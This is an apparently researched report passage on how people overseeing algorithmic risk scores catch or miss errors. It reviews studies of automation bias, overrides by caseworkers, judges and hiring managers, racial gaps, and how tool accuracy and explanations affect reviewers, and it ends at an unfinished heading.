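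In a second experiment, people's own ratings of each person's risk shifted with the scores they saw. The researchers used the same 40 profiles but lowered every score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, within the limits of 0 and 10. The first group's average rating was 3.88 and the second's was 5.96.

The scores that the two groups saw differed by at most six points, and their own ratings differed by about two. The false scores therefore shifted people's ratings by at least a third of the difference between the scores. By the researchers' own measure, averaged across defendants, the figure was 57%. A score can have this much influence without changing average accuracy, because a rating can move by a point or two without changing a prediction from "no" to "yes". When predictions do change, some may become right and others wrong.

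This second experiment had no group that saw the real scores and no group that saw no scores, so it can't show whether people resisted high scores more than low ones. It is also doubtful that it demonstrates automation bias, because participants couldn't have worked out from a profile of a few lines that a 7 should have been a 4. It is sensible to give weight to a tool that is usually better than one's own guess, even if an experimenter has secretly changed the number. The experiment does establish that when people can't detect an error in a forecast, a good fraction of that error carries through to their final decision.

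Green and Chen's experiments showed people real predictions, some of which were wrong, but did not plant errors. Seeing a score generally made their participants more accurate, unlike the COMPAS participants, perhaps because they were estimating a probability, and such an estimate can improve by a few points at a time. But the participants could not reliably judge their own performance or the model's.

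Green and Chen also found that the score's influence depended on the defendant's race. When a score implied a higher estimate of risk, it influenced participants 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black than if the defendant was white. When it implied a lower estimate, race made little difference. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score for Black defendants than for white defendants, and 21.5% less likely to go below it. If people treat wrong scores in the same way, a score that is too high will harm a Black defendant more and a reviewer will be less likely to correct it, but an average catch rate would not show this difference.

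None of these experiments shows whether people defer to algorithms in particular or to any advice that sounds competent. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands by attributing the same prediction to either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no sign that participants, including civil servants, followed the algorithm more. In one sample of the general public, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants did not. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert.

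People may follow a wrong algorithm and a wrong expert equally often, so a null result of this kind doesn't mean that they catch errors. It suggests that an office would not solve the problem by replacing its software with a consultant.

### Recommendations that professionals knew to be discriminatory

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. The researchers told participants that the advice was wrong, whereas in most planted-error experiments people have to discover this themselves.

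The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play applicants. For the hiring scenario, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received money, saw it tripled, and decided how much to return. The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant had done. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

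Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much each characteristic had counted in a grade, so professionals could see an Italian woman's low marks for gender and nationality on the screen.

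The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair model, they discriminated less by gender but not by nationality. Before seeing any applicants, 60% said they preferred Germans and 51% said they preferred men, although they rated gender as the least important characteristic. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

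The Commission has described the result in two ways. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the advice in 55% of cases. Someone who chose between two applicants by tossing a coin would agree with the advice half the time, so it is unlikely to have had a strong influence. The professionals may have paid little attention to either model and so followed both equally often, which would explain both descriptions.

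The generic model's advice is also hard to treat as wrong. It discriminated, but it predicted performance more accurately than the fair model, at about 91% against 85% on the data the researchers used to build the models. Professionals in the hiring scenario earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums, so those who cared only about their pay had a reason to follow the generic model. In interviews, the researchers found that participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, though only 13 of the professionals took part in the interviews and workshops.

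A warning may therefore fail even if everyone reads and understands it. A recruiter who knows that a recommendation is discriminatory may still think that following it will get her the better worker, whereas the Roseville officers who knew that a camera had misread a plate had no reason to act on the alert.

### Why some errors are easier to catch

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users deferred more to an AI's output as it became harder to verify, which suggests that people should catch more errors when they can check the answer. But they also need to know how to check it. The inexperienced radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them and still did very badly. For a beginner, a subtle shadow on a mammogram may be as uninformative as a defendant's age and charge.

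Expertise did much to protect people from wrong advice on mammograms and brain scans, where the evidence was in the image and experts could read it better. It may do less for estimates that nobody can verify. In a 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked people to value a house after a visit, with either a high or a low asking price in the brochure. The gap between the resulting valuations was 48% of the gap between the asking prices for students and 41% for professional estate agents. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals throw a pair of rigged dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who threw a low number gave an average of five months, and those who threw a high one gave eight. Despite their years of training, they had no correct sentence to compare the number with.

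At the Allegheny hotline, long-serving workers did no better than newcomers at handling scores that were too low. This may be because reading that a family has had two earlier investigations takes much less skill than interpreting a mammogram, so newcomers were at little disadvantage.

In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, whereas laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians too deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a judgement. How well expertise protects people therefore depends partly on whether they have already formed a judgement to compare with the advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research that links automation bias to people's confidence in their own decisions, which often grows with experience but isn't the same as skill.

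A larger error should be easier to notice, but it does more harm if nobody notices it. Suppose a caseworker moves her estimate a third of the way towards the score. An error of 3 points on a ten-point scale then shifts her estimate by 1 point, and an error of 6 shifts it by 2. But if an error of 6 makes her suspicious, it may shift her estimate by less than an error of 3 does. None of the experiments described here varied the size of the error enough to find the point at which people become suspicious. The COMPAS experiment, for instance, moved nearly every score by three points.

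Some rating errors also matter more to patients than others. The lowest two BI-RADS categories both mean that the finding is benign, so confusing them doesn't affect the patient, but picking a 2 instead of a 4 could mean a missed cancer. Dratsch and colleagues count both as wrong ratings, so an accuracy of 20% doesn't show how many patients would be harmed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar simulation with trainee doctors and avoids this problem. It groups the categories by what a doctor would do next and grades the recommended treatment separately.

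The frequency of errors matters too. In the mammogram experiment, the suggestions for the ten practice cases were all correct, but 30% of the later ones were wrong. In the trial in Pakistan, one group received errors in half its cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to clinical work, partly for this reason. Frequent errors may have kept the radiologists more alert than they would be at work, but the correct suggestions at the start may have made them more trusting than a real product would.

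The value of expertise also depends on the error rate. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong, and the radiologists had been as accurate as before with both right and wrong ones, the inexperienced group would have rated about 77% of mammograms correctly and the very experienced group about 80%. The gap would have shrunk from roughly ten percentage points to four. Both groups would have done worse than someone who copied every suggestion, because they would still have overruled nearly a fifth of the right ones. A hospital that wants experts mainly to catch wrong advice therefore gains most from them when the software is often wrong.

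### How far the results apply at work

Green and Chen write that experiments on Mechanical Turk can't replace evaluations in real workplaces. An online worker who reads 40 profiles in a quarter of an hour for a dollar or two has little reason to think hard about any of them. But radiologists, hospital clinicians and physicians in Pakistan also made more mistakes when the advice was wrong, and they were doing something close to their usual work, so the findings aren't peculiar to online samples. The small samples in the studies of professionals are a greater concern. Twenty-seven radiologists or 44 physicians are enough to detect a large effect, but not to estimate precisely how large it would be elsewhere.

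A written case also contains only what the experimenter put in it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed texts or structured tasks instead of live consultations. A doctor on a ward can ask the patient another question, order another test, or change her mind the next morning if the treatment hasn't worked. The Allegheny workers had a caller on the line and a database to search. Experiments that remove these opportunities probably underestimate how many wrong recommendations people eventually correct, although a correction the next morning may come too late.

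Other workplace conditions make errors more likely. The physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes for each case and no other patients waiting. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Rohan Khera and colleagues, in an editorial on the Jabbour experiment, expected clinicians' usual time pressures to worsen errors from automation bias. But people who have to answer for their decisions appear to be less prone to the bias, and participants in experiments rarely do. It isn't obvious which influence is stronger, and this may differ between a quiet clinic and an emergency department.

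*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The two groups' diagnoses, ordered tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly.

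This is reassuring about doctors' independence in general, but it doesn't show how they would have handled an error. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly sound, doctors who accepted them would have written much the same notes as doctors who had reached the same conclusions alone. The trial had no planted errors because the patients were real. It therefore measured something different from the experiments with planted errors, and the figures from one can't be used to correct those from the other.

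An office that wants to know how often its own staff catch errors would have to plant them in its own kind of file, and collecting enough cases could take a long time. If Dana's housing office made 5% of the recommendations wrong, to match what its caseworkers normally encounter, a caseworker who takes a dozen calls a shift would see an error about every other shift. The office would need nearly 170 such shifts to collect 100 errors, and even then a measured catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. Planting more errors would be faster, but caseworkers might notice that the score had become unreliable and check it more carefully than usual.

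## When people override scores in everyday use, and whether they are right to

In most offices, no one has planted errors in the scores or found a fault in them. The records show what score a caseworker saw and what she decided, but not which was right. A caseworker who often departs from the score may know things that the model doesn't, may care about something it wasn't built to predict, or may be guessing. Researchers have tried to find out which by listening to caseworkers' discussions, by showing the score in randomly chosen cases, and by comparing people who decided similar cases differently.

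### What caseworkers say about a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. For a random selection of reports, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. The score was based on 460 facts from past records but nothing from the new report. Teams were supposed to form a view before looking at the score.

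Caseworkers paid most attention to very high and very low scores and found the middle of the scale useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who had been removed from home. Caseworkers could have used this to interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score.

When a score agreed with the team's view, the team moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question it. When a score disagreed, caseworkers usually explained the difference and kept their decision. They said the tool relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to facts such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context. For example, one team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the county had already looked into the old concerns. Some explanations rested on a misunderstanding. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record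 to raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records.

These explanations are often reasonable, but they could also hide a fault. One team was surprised by a score of 1 and concluded that the family probably had no history. If a broken query had replaced the family's records with zeros, as happened in Allegheny County, the team would have seen the same low score and could have explained it the same way. A team that questions only the scores it disagrees with will also miss every wrong score that matches its own mistaken judgment.

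Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. They also found no association between scores and decisions, which they took as further evidence that the scores had little influence. The lack of association is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score may sometimes have mattered even if decisions depended mostly on the new report. The transcripts are better evidence, though they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

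### A score can help people who seem to ignore it

In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe a randomised trial they ran in another Colorado county. It covered 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers could see a score only for households chosen at random. The tool gave no recommendation, so we can't count overrides directly, but we can check whether workers investigated high-scoring children more often.

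Workers investigated about 30% of the children, and the rate was much the same at every score, whether or not the workers could see the score. But the children whose teams could see it later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and a wider index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. Investigation rates alone would not have shown these differences.

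The statistical evidence for these improvements is modest. The result for injuries narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.068), and the result for the index narrowly met it (p = 0.046). The estimated fall in injuries has also changed since the January 2025 draft of *Better Together?*, which put it at 29%.

Grimon and Mills think that the score helped teams to choose better among children with similar scores. They compared the children whom teams with and without the score had decided not to investigate. No investigation could have affected these children's health, so any difference in later harm must come from which children the teams left out. Those left out by teams with the score came to less harm, which suggests that these teams were better at recognising who was safe. Their notes also mentioned siblings and custody, and used words such as "new" or "prior", about 4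 percentage points more often. The score may have saved the teams some work in piecing together a family's history, so that they could concentrate on what had changed.

The trial also gives a rough check on decisions not to investigate the highest-scoring children. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers did not investigate, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, compared with 0.1 with it. Workers who saw a score of 20 and still did not investigate seem mostly to have had good reason, although this difference was also not statistically significant at the 5% level.

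In Douglas County, teams looked at the score after reaching an initial decision, while the teams in this trial kept deliberating after they saw it, which may have given the score more chance to affect the discussion. Even in Douglas County, if a score led someone to ask a better question about the next family, a transcript would not have shown that as a changed decision.

A score had a more direct effect in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals there, in which supervisors saw the score with the usual case records. They gave the highest-risk children more services and placed more of them in foster care, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Agreement with the score therefore rose in Northampton and stayed flat in Colorado,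 yet children seem to have benefited in both places.

Such effects may be smaller outside trials. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 American counties and found that adopting a risk tool reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%.

### Overrides and racial gaps in child welfare

An organisation may also want to know whom its overrides affect. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny County's hotline workers with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations after the county supplied better data. Accuracy here means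 agreement with the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Black and white screen-in rates, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Same gap, workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The result for race hardly changed, and it agrees with what De-Arteaga and colleagues found at the same hotline. But the result for accuracy reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from it. Workers can appear less or more accurate than the tool depending on how researchers identify children and which cases they exclude, so a manager shouldn't judge overrides by a difference of a few percentage points.

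The comparison of racial gaps has a weakness, because the hypothetical policy would investigate 58% of children and the workers investigated fewer than half. Investigating more families can by itself widen the gap. However, investigating only the 26% of children with the mandatory screen-in flag would still leave a gap of 11.7 points. The workers' gap was smaller than under either policy, so the difference in investigation rates probably doesn't explain why it was smaller.

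It is less clear that the workers were correcting the tool. In the reanalysis, the racial gap was already 7.8 points before the county had a tool, so the workers may largely have kept making decisions as they had before. Stapleton and colleagues also used recalculated scores, because the scores workers saw had often been wrong. Some of the apparent overrides therefore followed the score shown on the screen.

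In the Colorado trial, showing workers the score seems to have reduced a racial gap that came from their own judgment. Among children with below-median scores, workers who did not see the score investigated Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other children, while workers who saw it investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

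### Kentucky's judges

In June 2011 a new law in Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases from the state in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Over time the judges returned to their earlier habits.

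A rise in overrides like this could mean that judges had learned where the tool was weak, or that they had lost interest in it. To tell which, an analyst would have to check whether judges overrode the tool mainly in the kinds of cases it had predicted badly. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, whereas supporters of such tools had hoped that more defendants could be released without an increase in either.

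In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright used a detail of the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. According to *Algorithmic Help*, in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023), Kentucky's judges saw risk scores before June 2011 and afterwards also got a recommendation, but only for defendants with scores below a cut-off. Defendants just below and just above the cut-off pose nearly the same risk, so if judges start to treat them more differently once the recommendations begin, the recommendations are the likely reason. Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

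An earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), examined the racial gap in bail decisions. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, the gap was larger after the tool was introduced than before, and larger than it would have been if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright gave two reasons. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the lenient recommendations more readily. Individual judges also overrode these recommendations more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

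These reasons call for different remedies, and a statewide override rate for each race would mix them. An auditor should compare how the same judge treats similar defendants, and separately compare the counties. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for regional trends. That doesn't contradict Albright's result, because Stevenson studied who stayed in jail and Albright studied what kind of bail judges set.

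### Whether judges' overrides improve on the tool

None of this shows how often judges are right to override a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined this with 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. The city's tool recommended release in 84% of cases and detention in the rest. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the tool recommended release far more often, the judges made more harsh overrides (detaining someone the tool would release) than lenient ones, about 100 compared with about 86 in every thousand cases. The override rates alone make the judges seem much more lenient than the tool.

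A judge may override the tool only because she is stricter than its designers, so her overrides are weak evidence of how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

The judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers had to use other judges' decisions to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases almost at random among the judges on a shift, so those judges saw similar defendants. If one judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the researchers could see how such people behaved. No judge released all of them, so the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the result if one had. Without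 the random assignment, they could have concluded only that the share of judges who did worse than the tool was between 0% and 98%.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with releasing the same number of people by score. An estimated 10% of the judges did better than the tool, and the other 90% did not. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random.

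The good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often, so a court would have learned almost nothing about their skill by ranking them by override rate. Both groups overrode it at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar amounts of experience, although fewer of the good ones had worked in law enforcement.

These results apply to a court where the law gives judges only one goal at this stage: preventing missed court dates and new crimes while releasing most people. They also compare judges who have the tool with the tool alone, so they can't show whether the same judges would do worse without it. In Dane County, the tool alone did worse than the judges when Ben-Michael and colleagues counted both kinds of mistakes equally. But the study evaluated the tool's actual recommendations, which reflect its designers' choice of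 how many people to release. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often, so it could do well when judged on its ranking and badly when judged on its recommendations.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In hiring, people who overrode more did worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to perform. New employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer after the companies introduced the test.

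Managers could still choose whom they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions had employees who left sooner. If they had made exceptions because they noticed something valuable in an interview, their employees should have stayed at least as long as those of other managers.

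Companies don't usually learn how a rejected applicant would have done. But some green applicants whom managers had passed over got a job at the same company later, and they tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. This makes it harder to argue that the managers had spotted a hidden weakness in the green applicants.

A manager might also prefer a productive employee who leaves after six months to a slow one who stays for two years. Hoffman and colleagues measured output per hour at some of the companies and found no sign that managers were trading length of service for productivity. Managers could still have had aims that neither measure captures, such as finding someone who works well with the team.

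### Why people override

The best reason to override a score is private information, meaning information that the score does not use. If a reviewer's private information is useful, the cases she overrides should turn out differently from other cases with the same score, and in the direction she expected. In the mid-Atlantic court, all the judges had such information, but most used it badly. Angelova and colleagues surveyed them about what they considered when setting bail. The judges who used their information well reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

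How much information a reviewer has beyond what the score uses depends on the job. The Colorado tool did not use the new allegation, so workers always knew something important that the score left out. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. This may be one reason human discretion looks more useful in the child welfare trial than in the court, although the two studies also measured different outcomes.

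*Goals that the score omits* can justify an override even if the prediction is perfect. Colorado law requires workers to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a child with no history, even though the child's score may be low. It also forbids an investigation when the allegation isn't abuse or neglect, however high the score. Overrides made for such reasons cluster in recognisable kinds of cases and may look like mistakes when judged only by the outcome the tool predicts. Cheng and colleagues found that the Allegheny workers were also trying to achieve something different from what the tool predicted. But people can excuse almost any bad override afterwards by naming another goal, so an organisation should write down the permitted goals in advance and measure them as well as the predicted outcome.

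*Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports experiments on whether people distrust an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In several of them, participants had to use application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make practice forecasts. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would decide their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the people and many participants had seen that it was.

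Not everyone loses trust in an algorithm after seeing it err. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) mentions experiments in which people found the same argument more convincing from an "expert system" than from a human, and kept this preference after seeing the system err. If office staff do lose trust this way, it should show up as a run of overrides after a bad case, including overrides of scores for families who have nothing in common with that case.

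Whether the distrust is sensible depends on the mistake. If the housing office's model gives a family a 20% risk of entering a shelter and the family enters one, Dana has learned very little about the model, because one in five such families should. If she finds two shelter stays in the file that the score clearly ignored, she has good reason to doubt the scores of other families who have stayed in shelters. A manager who attributes distrust in both cases to algorithm aversion could discourage staff who are about to discover a fault in the model.

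*Fear of blame* makes people avoid the mistakes that others are most likely to notice. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody finds out that a person kept in jail would have behaved well. Albright suggests that Kentucky's lenient recommendations worked partly by making judges less liable for such mistakes. Judges could already see the score, so the recommendation mainly gave them something to cite if a release went wrong. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision because of the score. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to follow a score or override it, depending on who would be blamed for the mistake.

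An analyst can look for fear of blame by checking whether decisions change when responsibility changes but the information stays the same. Overrides that mostly go in one direction are a weaker sign, because a reviewer may sincerely believe that one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

In the mid-Atlantic court, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence. The change had no detectable effect on misconduct. It could reflect either distrust of the tool or fear of blame. A judge who had simply lost faith in the tool should also have become more willing to release people with high scores. If judges became more likely to detain people with low scores but no more willing to release those with high scores, a better explanation is fear of blame or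 a belief that the tool is too lenient.

### Reading a low override rate

Managers can't tell from the number of overrides alone whether reviewers are reducing errors. Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 cases and override 50 recommendations. In the first, 40 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers override 35 of them along with 15 correct ones, which reduces the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 20. In the second, 200 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers override 10 of them along with 40 correct ones, which increases the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 230.

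A manager can partly distinguish these offices, without knowing which recommendations are wrong, by comparing cases just above and just below the threshold. If the housing office's caseworkers visit 20% of the families with a score of 15, just below the threshold, and 90% of those with a 16, the recommendation determines the outcome in most of these cases. In the mid-Atlantic court, the release rate fell by only about 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so the judges were also using other information. A large jump doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive, because an office may want its staff to follow the recommendation in close cases. But if they follow it just as readily when the file contains strong evidence against it, they probably aren't reading the file.

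Hiding the score in some cases, as in the Dane County trial, gives a better test. If reviewers who can't see it agree with it much less than 95% of the time, the score is changing many decisions, and the manager needs to find out whether those changes are improvements. Some offices have such a comparison by accident. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) describe a large American county whose computer system could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which gave them about 130,000 observations.

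### Reading a high override rate

A high override rate may come from a few people or from everyone. Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers at the Allegheny hotline were far more likely to investigate a family than other workers who saw the same score. The senior workers may have known more, or they may have just needed less evidence before sending an investigator. An analyst comparing two reviewers should therefore hold constant the share of families they investigate, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges' release rates.

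Angelova and colleagues also tested whether overrides reflect useful information or noise. For each group of judges, they built a model that predicted the judges' decisions using only the facts the tool had. The model captured the judges' general habits but not whatever else influenced them in a particular case. The good judges did better than their model, so those other influences must have been useful. The other judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring everything else.

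A smaller office won't have enough cases for such a model, but it can give the same file to two reviewers who don't know each other's decision. If they override the same cases, they are responding to something in the file, which could be a shared prejudice or a shared insight. If they override different cases equally often, many of their overrides are probably noise, unless one reviewer had information that never reached the file. Dana may have visited a family because of how the caller sounded, which a colleague reading her notes a week later couldn't know. The comparison would be fairer if reviewers had to write down the fact that changed their mind, and do so before anyone knew the outcome. The office could then check that fact.

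If managers set a target for the override rate, reviewers can meet it without learning anything about a case. They can reverse a few borderline recommendations each week to raise their rate, or let some doubtful ones stand to lower it.

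## Working conditions that help or hinder reviewers

A manager who wants staff to make better overrides can choose a different tool, redesign the screen, train them, give them more time or make them ask permission. Some of these measures help people recognise wrong recommendations. Others only make people follow the score less, so they override more right recommendations as well. Researchers have tested most of these measures on students and online workers, and very few on professionals doing their ordinary jobs.

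### The accuracy of the tool

Better tools make fewer errors, but they may also make reviewers less attentive. In the simple model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, checking a case takes effort, and reviewers make that effort only if they doubt the tool's recommendation enough. Suppose a reviewer opens the file whenever she sees more than a 10% chance that the recommendation is wrong, and always decides correctly after reading it. If the tool is right 85% of the time, she opens every file and makes no mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, she opens none, and 5% of her decisions are wrong.

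To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform for a staged task. Each judged 44 applications for a software job and had to pick out the people who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had measured adults' skills, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew how accurate it was. Those with the 85% AI followed it more often than those with the 75% AI and spent less time on each application.

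The accuracy of the recruiters' decisions hardly differed. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the regression results that they were right in 72.3% of cases without AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. The gap between the two tools is statistically significant only on a second measure, a ten-point scale that also reflects the recruiters' confidence.

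Collins points out that anyone who copied the better tool would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters who used it were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have overturned at least 12% of its correct recommendations, even if they caught none of its errors. Inattention can't explain why they did worse than the tool. Even if they had stayed equally alert, a better tool would have helped them little. For example, reviewers who catch 60% of errors and overturn 20% of correct recommendations would be right 75% of the time with the weaker tool and 77% with the better one. The model's assumption that people who check are always right also fails here, since recruiters without AI were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

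Collins also questions the instructions. They described the better tool as right in the "vast majority" of cases and the weaker one in the "large majority", and differed in several other phrases, so the wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the accuracy did. The experiment is a poor reason to buy a less accurate tool, but it does suggest that reviewers will spend less time on each case as their tools improve, so a manager shouldn't assume that they will catch the same share of errors.

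### What appears beside the score

Reviewers can catch most faults only if they can open the raw records, as the Allegheny workers could. Many designers would also show them how the model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps people notice large mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about an apartment and a model's predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, which in its simpler version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

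A pricing formula overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it did not account for how unusual that combination is. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who used a more complex model with its formula hidden. Everyone would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely.

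Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers in the model's formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In their last experiment, some participants saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants' estimates moved further from the model's inflated price, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. However, the message appeared only where the model was badly wrong. In an office, many unusual cases would have correct scores, and warnings on those might lead reviewers to override them needlessly.

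The formula helped the researchers, who chose the odd apartments after seeing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. This suggests giving the weights to the analyst who looks for weak spots and the inputs to Dana, who can compare them with the file.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations help when they make checking much easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

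On small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference. On the largest, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions and solved more mazes overall, so they weren't just rejecting more advice. A route written out as "left, up, right" helped no more than having no explanation, presumably because it took so long to follow. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result shows that making the flaw conspicuous can matter a lot.

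Few explanations of real scores contain anything as obvious as a line through a wall. That may be why heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm that a biased model did to clinicians' diagnoses, and why explanations did not detectably raise the catch rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. For the housing office, the nearest equivalent to the blue line would be a screen that shows "shelter stays: 0" beside a file that lists two. Such a mismatch can reveal a fault, but not a model error.

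### Judging before the score appears

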